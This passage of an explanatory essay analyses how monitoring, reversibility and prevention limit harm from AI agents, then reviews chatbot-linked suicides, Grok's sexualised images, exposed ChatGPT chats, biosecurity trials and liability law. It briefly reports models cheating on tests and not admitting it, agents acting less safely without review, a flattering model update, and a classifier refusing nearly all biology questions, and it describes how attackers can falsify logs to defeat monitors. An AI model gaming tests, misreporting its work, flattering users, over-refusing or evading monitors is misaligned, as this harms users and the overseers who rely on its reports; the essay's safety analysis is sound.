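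A monitor also needs time to gather enough evidence to act. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a monograph by two Federal Reserve researchers, gives the example of a trading agent whose borrowing is rising and will reach a limit in 20 seconds. A monitor checks the agent ten times a second. Because each check gives only weak evidence and false alarms must be rare, the monitor needs about 35 checks on average before it can act. Those checks take about 3.5 seconds and the response takes another 0.05 seconds, well within the 20 seconds available.

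If the monitor checked every 30 seconds, the same 35 checks would take more than 17 minutes. At one check a second, they would take 35 seconds, which is still longer than the 20 seconds available. By the monograph's formula, the monitor must check at least every 0.57 seconds just for the average delay to equal the time available. Even then, the agent would pass the limit about half the time or more, so a developer needs a detection time well below the time to harm.

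A fast monitor doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing. Nagaraj and Lee describe a coding agent whose monitors count its destructive operations but not what it destroys. If the agent switches from deleting scratch files to deleting the company's main code at the same rate, the count stays the same, and more monitors of the same kind wouldn't detect the change either. The detection time is then infinite, so the harm always comes first.

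### Expected harm

The timing condition covers one harmful event, but a developer has to judge a system in which harm may or may not occur, may be large or small, and may or may not be repairable. Nagaraj and Lee adapt the formula that banks use for loans, in which the expected loss is the probability that the borrower defaults, times the share of the debt that the bank will not recover, times the amount owed. Their version for an AI agent is

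expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × reach

and they break down the first two factors as follows:

probability = 1 − (1 − h)^T

severity = magnitude × (1 − recoverability)

recoverability = P(detected in time) × P(repaired if detected)

Here *h* is the chance that any one step the agent takes is harmful, and *T* is the number of consequential steps in a session, such as payments or changes to records. The chance that all *T* steps are harmless is (1 − h)^T, so the chance of at least one harmful step is 1 − (1 − h)^T. With h = 0.004 and T = 12, this is about 4.7%. With the same *T* and h = 0.18, the figure Nagaraj and Lee use for an agent under attack, it is about 91%. Doubling *T* to 24 raises these probabilities to 9.2% and 99%, so they grow more slowly than the number of steps.

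The formula includes the timing condition by counting only errors detected in time. Suppose a company detects 90% of an agent's wrong refunds before the money is gone, and gets the money back in 95% of those cases. The recoverability is 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%, so a wrong $100 refund costs the company $14.50 on average. Because the two chances multiply, a company that detects every error but can't repair any has a recoverability of zero.

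For repairable harm, the formula makes prevention and detection interchangeable. If an agent has *h* = 0.004 and a recoverability of 85%, its developer could cut expected harm about tenfold in either of two ways. It could prevent nine in ten harmful steps, lowering *h* to 0.0004, or raise recoverability to 98.5%, which would require detection and repair each to succeed more than 98.5% of the time. The developer can choose whichever is cheaper or quicker to build. If the harm is irreversible, recoverability is zero whatever the developer spends on it, so the developer can reduce expected harm only by lowering its probability, magnitude or reach.

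### The necessity of prevention

Nagaraj and Lee turn this last point into a theorem. Their running example is a customer-service agent that can, among other things, send payments that nobody can recall. The company can spend money on three safeguards: review of the agent's actions, means of reversing them or limiting their reach, and prevention, which makes the irrevocable payments impossible. The theorem rests on four assumptions:

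1. Losses add up. The total harm is the sum of the individual losses, each reduced by whatever fraction the safeguards remove.
2. Review and reversal work well on repairable losses. Each extra unit of either removes the same proportion of what is left, so enough spending reduces these losses to almost nothing.
3. Review and reversal do nothing about irreversible losses. Only prevention reduces them, and each one is at least as large as some threshold, here $50,000.
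4. The company judges a design by the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions, under the worst of a fixed list of attack scenarios.

Now suppose that the company spends without limit on review and reversal and nothing on prevention. The repairable losses vanish, and the irreversible ones stay exactly as they were. In the worst scenario, about 0.59% of sessions contain an irreversible loss. In a million sessions, the worst 1% is 10,000 sessions, and about 5,900 of them contain a loss of at least $50,000. Spread over the 10,000, this comes to at least $29,500 each. With the unrounded probability, Nagaraj and Lee get about $29,700. In general,

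average loss in the worst 1% ≥ threshold × probability ÷ 0.01

as long as the probability is below 1%. The company in the example will tolerate only $2,500, so no amount of review and reversal makes the design acceptable. When Nagaraj and Lee simulate the irreversible losses instead of using the threshold, the average comes to about $148,000, because many of the losses are far larger than $50,000. A designer can do this calculation before building anything, with only an estimate of how often the irreversible event would happen and how bad it would be.

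Nagaraj and Lee also compute the cheapest design that meets the tolerance. It removes about 99% of the irreversible actions from the agent's reach, even though they set the unit cost of prevention at more than three times that of either of the other safeguards. A company might do this by denying the agent permission to make irreversible payments and sending them through a separate channel with its own authorisation.

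The fourth assumption matters because the design without prevention would have passed under a different measure. Many banks use the 99th percentile, the loss that 99% of sessions stay below. Irreversible losses occur in fewer than 1% of sessions, so the 99th percentile may not reflect any of them. In the simulation, more review and reversal brought the 99th percentile below $2,500, but the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions never fell below that amount.

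The $2,500 tolerance is also looser than it sounds. An average loss of $2,500 across the worst 1% of sessions works out to $25 per session across all sessions. Over a million sessions, that is $25 million, or 500 irreversible losses of $50,000 each. A company could set aside money to cover lost payments, but no such reserve can undo the leak of a medical record.

### Review that can block the harmful action

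In a separate simulation, Nagaraj and Lee assume that review is more effective. Reviewers can stop an irreversible payment, and they block 90% of the harmful actions they look at. But their capacity is limited, so they cover a smaller share when many alerts arrive at once. With review alone, an irreversible loss still occurs in about 0.066% of sessions, or about 660 times a year for a company with a million annual sessions. The median irreversible loss in the simulation is $80,000, so about half of the 660 would be at least that large, and the total would be at least $26 million.

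This result would satisfy a rule that allowed an irreversible event in at most one session in a thousand. At this volume, that rule permits 1,000 such events a year, though it may look strict for a single session. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that limiting the probability per session does not adequately protect against irreversible events at realistic volumes, and that the system should make those events impossible.

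Nagaraj and Lee chose plausible values for all the parameters in these examples and estimated none of them from real agents, so the figure of 660 events is not a forecast. If a company's agents attempted irreversible payments a hundred times less often, it would have about seven events a year with the same reviewers.

Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that the theorem depends mostly on its third assumption, that review cannot stop the irreversible action. If review blocks a share *q* of such actions, losses fall to (1 − *q*) times their original size. Reducing the $29,700 bound to $2,500 requires *q* to exceed about 92%, and reducing the simulated $148,000 to the same level requires it to exceed about 98%. The simulated reviewers block 90% of what they look at, so they would meet neither threshold.

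These thresholds also assume that reviewers miss large and small losses equally often. If the biggest thefts are the best disguised, *q* has to be higher still. Some classifiers block more than 98% of attempts that use a known technique, as Anthropic's new one did with the jailbreak Amazon had reported. But the company needs a figure for the attacks it will face, including unreported ones.

Whether *q* is zero or 95% depends on how the company built the system. Suppose two companies use the same agent and equally good reviewers. At the first, payments leave at once and the reviewers read the log in the afternoon, too late to stop any irrevocable payment, so *q* is zero and the theorem applies in full. At the second, each payment waits until a reviewer approves it, and *q* might be 95%. This review is really a preventive safeguard, because it acts before the harm. This is why Nagaraj and Lee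 call their result "an architecture claim" that has to be defended for each system.

Read this way, the theorem seems close to a truism, since a check that comes after an irreversible act cannot undo it. It is still useful because it quantifies the shortfall. In the example, even perfect review in the afternoon would leave losses almost twelve times what the company will accept, which a manager who has just hired fifty reviewers may not realize.

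AI agents can act less safely when nobody checks their actions first. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) took records of agents at work, cut them off just before a risky decision and asked 20 models for the next step. It then changed one feature of the situation at a time. Two of the features match terms in the argument above: *oversight*, whether somebody can review or intercept the action before it takes effect, and *reversibility*, whether anyone can restore things afterwards. When the experiment removed the review before execution, 52.3% of the cases in which the models had acted safely became unsafe.

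Part of this effect may arise without the agent behaving any worse, because an email prepared for the wrong customers does no harm if a person must confirm it but is harmful if it goes out at once. Still, the models should have noticed the difference and become more careful. AI judges graded the answers, and the tasks contained no attackers, so the figure does not cover deliberate attacks. It does suggest that a company that drops an approval step to save time cannot count on the agent to be more careful in response.

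### Making time for detection

A company can sometimes make an irreversible action reversible by building in a delay. For example, a payment system can hold an agent's transfers for a day before they become final, or a storage system can keep deleted files for a month. This leaves time to detect a harmful action and undo it. Nagaraj and Lee class such delays as prevention because the company has to build them before the agent runs. That is fair, but a delay doesn't help without detection, since a fraudulent payment that nobody checks during the day will still go through.

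The delay before an action takes effect has to be longer than the time needed to detect and stop a bad one. If a company needs three hours to notice and cancel a bad transfer, holding payments for a day protects nearly everyone, but holding them for one hour only inconveniences honest customers. Some actions can't be usefully delayed. A trading agent is of little use if it has to wait a day before buying shares, so the company needs a hard limit on the size of the agent's orders instead.

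Nagaraj and Lee also make the broader claim that monitoring cannot reduce the risk of irreversible events that happen in an instant, because a monitor detects such an event only once it has happened. If these events arrive at an average rate Λ, the chance of at least one within a time *T* is 1 − e^(−ΛT). With one event every ten years on average, the chance is about 10% a year, however many monitors the company has. The company can lower Λ only by taking the dangerous action away from the agent.

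This holds only if monitoring cannot affect the rate, as Nagaraj and Lee assume. In many cases it can, because the irreversible act comes at the end of a long series of steps. When OpenAI replayed the attack on Hugging Face through its new monitoring, the alert came more than 30 hours before the break-in. Shutting an agent down at that point lowers the chance of the irreversible act without removing any of the agent's abilities. The timing condition should therefore cover the whole sequence, starting with the first step a monitor could recognise. The claim about instant events is right for actions that come without warning, such as an agent deleting a customer database because it misread one instruction.

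### When an attack also weakens detection

A developer can estimate expected harm by multiplying the average probability of a harmful action by its average severity and average reach, but the result is correct only if the three factors vary independently. An attack raises all three at once. An attacker who takes over an agent makes it do harmful things, alters the logs to hide the evidence and uses the agent's permissions to get into more accounts. Banks call a related problem *wrong-way risk*, in which a customer owes them more as the customer becomes less able to pay.

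The table uses the values from Nagaraj and Lee's simulation for an ordinary session and one under attack, with an invented harm of $1,000 for each account reached.

| | Ordinary session | Session under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a step is harmful | 0.4% | 18% |
| Chance of a harmful action in 12 steps | 4.7% | 91% |
| Recoverability | 85% | 25% |
| Reach, in accounts | 1 | 2.5 |
| Expected harm | $7 | $1,700 |

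An attack makes the expected harm about 240 times as large. If 3% of sessions are under attack, as in the simulation, the true average is about $58 a session. A developer who averages each row over all sessions and then multiplies the averages gets about $13. In the full simulation, which includes irreversible payments and several kinds of harm, the gap is proportionally smaller, but the true average loss of $1,775 a session is still more than twice the $838 from multiplying the averages.

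The error is much larger for the worst cases. Attacks make up only 3% of the sessions but 98% of the worst 1%, so a developer who looked only at ordinary sessions would miss most of the serious losses. These figures are illustrative too, but the mechanism is familiar from ransomware, which often deletes a company's backups before it locks the files.

Because of wrong-way risk, the planted-case tests described earlier overstate how well a detector works. Testers who hide harmful conversations in ordinary logs measure detection only under normal conditions. They should also plant cases in which the attacker has switched off some of the logging or raised hundreds of false alarms to keep the staff busy. Response times should be tested under similar conditions, because a Sunday-morning drill with one alert is poor evidence of how quickly staff would respond to five hundred.

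The risk is smaller when nobody is attacking. An agent that misreads an instruction leaves its logs alone, so detection works as well as it usually does. An agent that misbehaves on its own initiative poses a risk somewhere between that of an honest mistake and that of an attack, since AISI found that models that cheated on tests often did not admit it.

### One model, many users

Nagaraj and Lee mainly study how many agents can fail together. An insurer that covers 100,000 houses can predict its yearly payments quite well because a fire in one town does not start a fire in another. Those predictions fail if the houses all have the same faulty boiler. Thousands of companies build agents on the same few models, so a jailbreak or a bad update that affects one agent can affect all of them on the same day.

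Suppose 100,000 businesses each run an agent built on the same model, and each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of a failure that costs $10,000. If the failures are independent, about 100 agents fail each day and the total cost is about $1 million, with little variation. If the failures all come from one fault in the shared model, no agents fail on 999 days out of 1,000, and on the remaining day all 100,000 fail at a cost of $1 billion. The average daily cost is the same, but in the worst 1% of days the loss per agent averages about $13 in the first case and $1,000 in the second.

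Adding more agents does not help in the second case. Nagaraj and Lee prove that as the number of agents grows, the average loss in the worst cases approaches

M × p ÷ (1 − τ) + μ

where *M* is the loss per agent from the shared failure, *p* is its probability, *μ* is the average loss from everything else, and *τ* is 0.99 if the company looks at the worst 1% of cases. The number of agents does not appear in this formula. In their simulation, a company needs a reserve of $2,245 to cover a single agent's repairable losses in all but the worst 1% of cases. With 256 independent agents it needs $153 for each, but with 256 agents on a shared model it needs $782.

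Shared failures also make the timing condition harder to meet. When all the agents fail within an hour, staff have no early cases to learn from before other users are affected, and reviewers have 100,000 alerts instead of 100. A shared failure is easier to notice and to correct centrally, though. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update reached everyone within two days, but the company learned of the problem within days and fixed it for everyone at once. The worst case is a fault that stays hidden until something triggers it everywhere at the same time, such as a jailbreak posted online.

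Monitors can share a failure too. If a fraction *r* of each monitor's error variance comes from a source they all share, such as a common log, averaging the readings of *N* monitors leaves r + (1 − r)/N of one monitor's error variance. With r = 0.5, five monitors leave 60% and a thousand still leave 50%, while five monitors with no shared error would leave 20%. The time needed to detect a violation shrinks in the same proportion, so adding monitors that share this error soon does little to speed up detection. An attacker who falsifies the common log can fool all of them. A company that uses one model both to run its agents and to monitor them takes a similar risk, since a jailbreak that works on the agent may also work on the monitor.

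For irreversible harms, Nagaraj and Lee's model leaves two ways to reduce the shared part of the risk. A company can prevent the dangerous action, or it can reduce the fraction of its agents that one failure can hit. If *g* is the fraction exposed and *c* the fraction of the shared risk that prevention removes, the remaining shared risk is proportional to g × (1 − c). Preventing 80% while half the agents are exposed therefore leaves the same shared risk as preventing 90% while all of them are. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes the unexposed half has no shared failures, when agents moved to another company's model would share that model's faults. But the two models would probably not fail on the same day, so staff who saw the first fail would have some time to prepare for a failure in the second.

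## Harms that money cannot repair

Detection protects people best when someone can measure the harm and repay it, as with card fraud. Suppose a thief uses a stolen card number to buy a £158 coat. The purchase appears on the cardholder's statement with a date, an amount and the name of a shop she has never visited. She calls the bank, which cancels the card and refunds the £158.

According to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, criminals took £594.9 million from British cards in 2025, in 3.78 million cases that averaged £158 each, and banks refund the customer in almost every case. Losses were about 5.7p per £100 spent, and the rate has stayed between 5.7p and 8.4p since 2016. A bank can budget for a cost that steady and keep reserves or buy insurance for a bad year. *Nilson Report* (2025), a trade newsletter, put worldwide card fraud at $33.41 billion in 2024, slightly less than the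 year before.

Even with card fraud, banks don't rely only on detecting it afterward. In 2025 they stopped £1.33 billion of attempted fraud before anyone lost money, nearly 70% of what thieves tried to take. A refund also only moves the loss from the cardholder to the bank, because the thief keeps whatever they bought.

Refunds work less well when criminals trick people into sending the money themselves. British victims lost £576.4 million this way in 2025, and UK Finance reports that banks reimbursed 61% of it. A widow who sends money to a supposed surgeon on an oil rig can see every payment on her bank statement, but nothing on it shows that he doesn't exist. Victims of romance and investment scams can take years to realise they have been deceived, so many of the cases that banks recorded in 2025 probably began well before that year.

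### Repairable and irreparable harm

Banks hold capital, a reserve of their own money, to absorb unexpected losses. Nagaraj and Lee argue that a company can't hold something similar against the harm its AI agents do, because three properties of capital have no equivalent for that harm.

A bank can hold one capital reserve against both bad mortgages and stolen card payments because it measures both losses in money. If an AI agent leaks a password, sends money to the wrong account and breaks a privacy rule in one session, nobody can add up the harms without deciding how many dollars a privacy breach is worth. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) lists 66 types of harm, and there is no agreed rate for converting one into another.

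Safeguards are also not interchangeable the way capital is. A dollar in reserve covers a dollar of loss wherever it arises, but a company with no backups cannot use spare reviewers to restore a deleted database.

The third property is reversibility, and Nagaraj and Lee see no workaround when it is missing. Holding a reserve assumes that a later payment can repair the loss. If an agent copies a hospital's patient records to a stranger's server, the stranger still has the records after the hospital pays the patients.

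Both financial and non-financial harms can be reversible or irreversible. Nagaraj and Lee list an irrevocable payment among the irreversible harms, while a leaked password becomes useless once its owner changes it. Khan and Prithula therefore treat reversibility as a separate attribute that makes a harm more or less serious, whatever its type.

A harm is irreparable only if nobody can undo the event or make the victim whole. For example, nobody can recall an irrevocable $50,000 transfer, but an insurer can fully replace the victim's money.

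| | Repairable | Irreparable |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | A card payment that the bank refunds; an irrevocable transfer that an insurer covers | Life savings that nobody refunds; a small firm that fails before its money comes back |
| Not financial | A leaked password that its owner changes in time; deleted files with a backup | A death; a leaked diagnosis; a sexual image that strangers have copied |

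Most financial harm still belongs in the left column, and much of the worst non-financial harm belongs in the right column. The theorem that only prevention can bring irreversible losses within a company's tolerance therefore matters most for the harms in the bottom right cell.

### Suicide and mental-health crises

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents found his conversations with ChatGPT when they searched his phone afterwards, and in August they sued OpenAI. Their complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* alleges that he started using the chatbot for schoolwork and later confided in it about ending his life. It also alleges that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that OpenAI did not end any conversation or bring in a person in response.

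If the complaint is right, OpenAI's software detected the danger months before the death, but the company had not connected the software to any response. In terms of the timing condition, detection would then have taken seconds, with no response following. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death and told the court that the model had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be true, because a model can recommend a helpline and then continue the conversation.

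OpenAI acknowledged on the day of the lawsuit that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can weaken as a conversation grows longer. This is a problem because the people most at risk may be those who talk to the model for hours. At the end of September 2025 it introduced parental controls, which can alert a parent when the system detects signs of acute distress. The controls work only if parent and child have linked their accounts. In October it released a model update that it said gave far fewer inadequate answers in such conversations.

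These safeguards did not help the Raines, and later lawsuits allege that they still leave gaps. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports on a boy who, according to his parents, on 30 March 2026 asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life. He died 23 days later. The parents say that OpenAI alerted neither them nor the authorities, although it could have flagged the conversation or restricted his account. "I was asleep in the same house, yet it didn't wake anyone up," his mother said. No court has tested these claims yet, but 23 days would have been enough time for even a slow human review.

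Tech Justice Law (2026), one of the groups representing the Habibs, filed two more suits against OpenAI the same day, and together the three suits allege mental-health harms as well as the death. Some of these harms can be partly repaired. A person who comes out of a delusion that a chatbot encouraged may recover with treatment but may not get back a lost job or marriage.

### Sexual images of real people

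From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, to edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis or less. Grok posted the results publicly, often in replies to the women's own pictures. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X has sued in the past, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images, and its count doesn't show how many were of real people who had not agreed.

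Detection was almost instant because the images were public and the victims' friends could see them, but it did little good. Three million images appeared in 11 days, or about 190 a minute. At that rate, even if each image were removed two days after it was posted, about half a million would be online at any time. Deleting a post also didn't remove the copies that others had saved.

X limited Grok's image-editing feature to paying subscribers on 9 January 2026. Five days later it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. By then, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom had opened an investigation.

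X eventually adopted a refusal rule, a preventive safeguard that many rival image tools already had. The rule needed no new research, so X could have applied it before launch. Such a rule also barely affects honest users, because hardly anyone has a good reason to undress a stranger in a photograph.

The abuse on Grok was unusually easy to see. Someone who makes such a picture with an open-weight model on his own computer leaves no post or log. The woman in it might learn of it from a colleague a year later, or might never learn of it.

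### Exposed personal data

In the summer of 2025, the magazine *Fast Company* found nearly 4,500 ChatGPT conversations in Google search results, some of them about users' mental health or relationships. The users had shared a link to the conversation and ticked a box that let search engines find it. Many had probably not understood what the box did. OpenAI removed the option within about a day of the report and worked with search engines to take the conversations out of their results. The news site 404 Media then reported that a researcher had already collected nearly 100,000 shared conversations.

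OpenAI's quick correction stopped further exposure but could not remove the copies already made. A user whose conversation contained a password could change the password, but one who had written about an affair or an abortion could only hope that nobody had read it or would connect it to them. To prevent the exposure, OpenAI would have had to leave out the box or test before launch whether people understood it.

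The harm from a leak often begins long after it. An ex-husband or an employer may find a conversation years later, and the victim may never learn where they got it. The breach records described earlier show that companies can take months to discover an intrusion. Until they do, no one can start to work out what the thief did with the data.

In March 2023, a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed billing details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period, including names, email addresses and the last four digits of card numbers. No one can buy anything with the four digits alone, but a fraudster who combines them with the other details can pose convincingly as the subscriber's bank on the telephone. A bank can refund money the subscriber loses this way, but it can't undo the exposure of a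 conversation title.

### Biological weapons

A biological attack becomes known when people fall ill, and even then it may look like an accident. In 1984, members of a religious commune in Oregon contaminated salad bars with salmonella and made 751 people sick. Health officials first suspected the restaurants' food handlers. About a year later, members of the group talked to investigators, and officials learned that the outbreak was deliberate. If an attacker had used a chatbot, it would take even longer to establish that. With a contagious disease, every day of delay also brings new infections.

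Researchers test in advance how much AI could help someone cause this harm, rather than wait for a real case. The most careful trial so far, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with AI models and the internet, or with the internet alone. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from genetic material.

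Four people in the group with AI (about 5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, against five (6.6%) in the group without it, a difference too small to mean anything. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. For example, 69% of them succeeded in growing cells, against 55% of the other group, which narrowly missed statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

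This is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent virologists. It is weak evidence against a moderate effect, and it provides little information about people with some training, who may gain more because they already have the manual skills. The models tested are also more than a year old, and current ones are much stronger. Trials take months to run and write up, so developers will always have released newer models by the time results appear.

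The lack of any publicly documented attack that AI made possible is even weaker evidence. By the 3/*n* rule from testing, three years without an attack show only that the true rate is probably below one a year. Suppose the rate without AI is one attack in 20 years, and AI has raised it to one in four years. The chance of three years without an attack would then be 47%, compared with 86% if AI had made no difference. Someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should still give the fivefold increase a probability of about one in three.

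Three years without a serious incident could mean either that the safeguards worked or that they were unnecessary. Credit card companies can tell the difference because thieves test their safeguards thousands of times an hour.

### Why these harms are harder to detect

Unlike card fraud, most of the harms above do not leave a record of each loss, and an investigator has to work out what would have happened without the AI system.

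A chatbot might have 800 million weekly users, about as many as ChatGPT had in October 2025. At the worldwide suicide rate of about nine deaths per 100,000 people a year, about 72,000 of those users would be expected to die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. If it raised the rate by 1%, another 720 people would die, spread over more than a hundred countries, and no national statistics office would notice. The developer would find the effect only by looking for it, for example by comparing users of two versions of the model, and privacy law might keep it from learning who had died.

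Victims also report these harms less often than financial losses. Someone who has lost £158 has good reason to call the bank, because the call brings the money back. A woman who reports a sexual image of herself may have to show it to a police officer, and reporting it may lead more people to see it. People who die can't report what happened, and their families may not think to look for a chatbot's part in the death, or may prefer not to know.

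Finally, people dispute what caused the harm. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, after ChatGPT had allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026), his estate and his mother's estate are suing OpenAI separately. A federal judge let both cases proceed, partly because the chatbot might have caused one death but not the other. The complaint by Soelberg's own estate also mentions a divorce and a history of alcohol abuse, which OpenAI's lawyers can offer as other explanations.

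*Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) works through use cases to show the difficulties a technical expert would face in proving that an AI system had a fault and that the fault caused the harm. The system's outputs are hard to predict and its inner workings don't show why it produced them, whereas an engineer can physically examine a broken brake cable.

Human oversight doesn't help much with rare harms either. Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) point out in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* that AI systems produce too much for people to check every result, that a sample will contain few cases of a rare harm, and that people react slowly and may notice a harm too late. They conclude that oversight is useful only against faults that recur systematically. By that standard, it is useful against a fault like the flattering GPT-4o update but not against harm in a single conversation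 with a suicidal teenager.

### Paying afterwards

Victims can sue, and although damages can't undo a death, the prospect of paying them can make a developer more careful beforehand. When harm is irreparable, this deterrent is most of what a lawsuit can do for people other than the victims. This leaves open whether the deterrent is strong enough to replace safety rules that apply before release.

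Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; journal version 1984) is the standard analysis of the choice between liability and regulation, which it says depends on four factors. Liability works better when companies know more about their risks than a regulator does, because it leaves the decisions to them. It works worse when a company could not pay for all the harm it might do, or when its victims might never sue. The fourth factor, administrative cost, often favours liability because courts have work to do only after a harm.

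A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), puts the second and third of these into a formula. Let *x* be what a company spends on care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident, *h* the harm, *y* the company's assets and *q* the chance that somebody sues after an accident. Society does best if the company minimises

x + p(x) × h

but the company minimises

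x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

because it pays only if somebody sues, and then no more than it owns. Unless *q* is 1 and the company can pay in full, it spends too little on care.

In a hypothetical example, a developer could spend $50 million on a safeguard that cuts the yearly chance of a $20 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The safeguard is worth buying because it prevents $100 million of expected harm a year. But if the company has only $5 billion and there is a 60% chance that somebody sues, the safeguard lowers its expected bill by only $15 million (0.5% × 60% × $5 billion), so the company would lose money by buying it. Even a company that could pay the full $20 billion would save money by buying the safeguard only if the chance of a lawsuit were above 50%.

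Anything that makes harm harder to detect lowers *q*, the chance that victims sue. Shavell, writing about health and environmental risks, notes that victims might not sue when harm is hard to trace or widely dispersed. A woman can't sue over an image she never learns about, and a family won't sue over a chat if they never open the phone. For a biological attack, the limit is *y*, the amount a developer can pay, because no developer could pay for the damage from a pandemic. Both *q* and *y* tend to be high for financial harm, so detection and liability work well together there.

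In Shavell's model, it is usually best to combine rules with liability. The regulator can't see each company's circumstances and has to set one standard for all, which is too strict for low-risk companies and too lax for high-risk ones. Adding liability allows the regulator to set a lower standard, because the threat of lawsuits leads the riskier companies to do more than the standard requires. If that threat is weak enough, though, liability adds nothing to the standard.

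The main counterargument in the case of AI is that a regulator knows too little to write a good standard. Kretschmer and colleagues cite a draft of the European Union's AI Act that required training data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", which no large dataset could meet. They would instead rely mainly on liability, divided between developers and the companies that use their models. A company facing a lawsuit would need to know what data went into its system and how to retrain it after a breach.

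Their criticism of the draft is fair, but the remedy suits recurring errors that a company can correct, such as a biased credit score. In 2025, OpenAI retrained its model after the first death, which retraining could not undo. Regulators' ignorance is also a weaker objection to simple rules. A regulator does not need to understand machine learning to require that an image tool refuse to undress real people.

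It is also hard to decide who should pay. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, thinks lawsuits handle many ordinary harms reasonably well but are a weak way to govern the development of frontier models. The contested cases involving these models are mostly about customers who misuse them to hurt a third party. Proposals to make the developer liable usually rest on negligence, so the developer pays only if it took less care than it should have. A court must then decide how much care was enough, so it ends up setting a safety standard after the harm has happened.

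British banks have a similar complaint about fraud. They have to refund their customers, but 66% of the scams in which victims send the money themselves begin online, on platforms that don't have to pay anything. UK Finance represents the banks and wants others to share the bill, but it is right that liability deters only if it falls on somebody who can prevent the harm.

*Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) summarises a further argument that scholars make for setting rules in advance. It cites the legal scholar Matthew Scherer, who observes that AI systems may be hard to control once they exist, but that this doesn't make their development any harder to direct. The argument is strongest for open-weight models, because a court can make the developer pay damages but can't make it take the copies back.

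Insurers might supply the missing deterrent. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that an insurer can act as a private regulator by inspecting developers, charging more for risky practices and refusing cover to those that won't meet a standard. But insurance also weakens developers' incentive to be careful, since somebody else will pay, so the insurer's oversight has to reduce risk by more than this increases it. Insurers don't always achieve that. Some have underpriced risks to win market share, and if AI insurers did the same, the race would move from developers to insurers.

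Trout proposes requiring developers to insure against catastrophes with a single specialised insurer, ideally one they own jointly. Without rivals, the insurer would have no reason to underprice, and joint ownership would give it a strong reason to watch careless members. Insurance can protect people from irreparable harm only through what the insurer requires of developers in advance. The insurer would also have to price events that have never happened, and Trout cites the insurance of nuclear accidents and terrorism as evidence that insurers can learn to do this. Trout works for a company that insures AI, although the company did not fund the research.

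A compensation fund pays victims without first establishing fault. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) proposed one for cases in which liability fails because nobody could have foreseen the harm. Victims would not have to prove negligence against a company with better lawyers, and they could be paid in months. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, examines vaccine injury schemes and nuclear liability conventions as models for harm that crosses borders. These schemes pool money so that victims can claim without a long dispute over blame. Tran doubts that governments should put public money behind private AI companies as they do for vaccines, which protect everybody, and thinks that rivalry between states makes a global scheme unlikely.

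A fund also won't deter carelessness unless each company's contribution depends on the risk it creates. If every developer pays the same, one that skips a safeguard saves the full cost of it but splits the cost of any resulting harm with the others. Families who have lost a child may not mainly want money. The Habib family is suing OpenAI for damages, but also to restrict children's access to ChatGPT until an independent party verifies that it is safe. Theirs is one of 33 coordinated suits against the company, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) describes families in a San Francisco courtroom who do not yet know whether the law can hold the company responsible.

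### What prevention costs

Preventing these harms means interfering with people who were never going to cause or suffer them. Fable 5's first biology classifier, for example, blocked nearly every biology question. Refusals can also cause the kind of harm they are meant to prevent. *Loneliness and Suicide Mitigation for Students Using GPT3-Enabled Chatbots* (Maples et al., 2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika, and 30 of them reported that it had stopped them from thinking about or attempting suicide. The study had no comparison group, so some of them might have recovered anyway. But a chatbot that answers every mention of suicide with a telephone number and ends the conversation would probably not have helped some of those 30.

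Detecting a crisis early enough to prevent a death requires people or software to read private conversations. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which would be about 1.2 million people a week. At ten minutes each, reading one conversation per person would take 5,000 full-time staff, all strangers reading what people have told nobody else. Users who know this may stop confiding in the chatbot, and then neither the software nor the reviewers can detect that they are in danger. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

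A simple rule shows how certain a developer should be before it steps in. Let *H* be the harm of failing to act when the danger is real, *C* the harm of acting when it is not, and *p* the probability that it is real. Acting is better if p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means

p > C ÷ (C + H)

If missing a real case is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act on anything above a 0.1% chance. If it is only ten times as bad, the threshold is about 9%. A wide margin therefore makes sense for questions about making viruses more contagious, where a false alarm delays a researcher by an afternoon.

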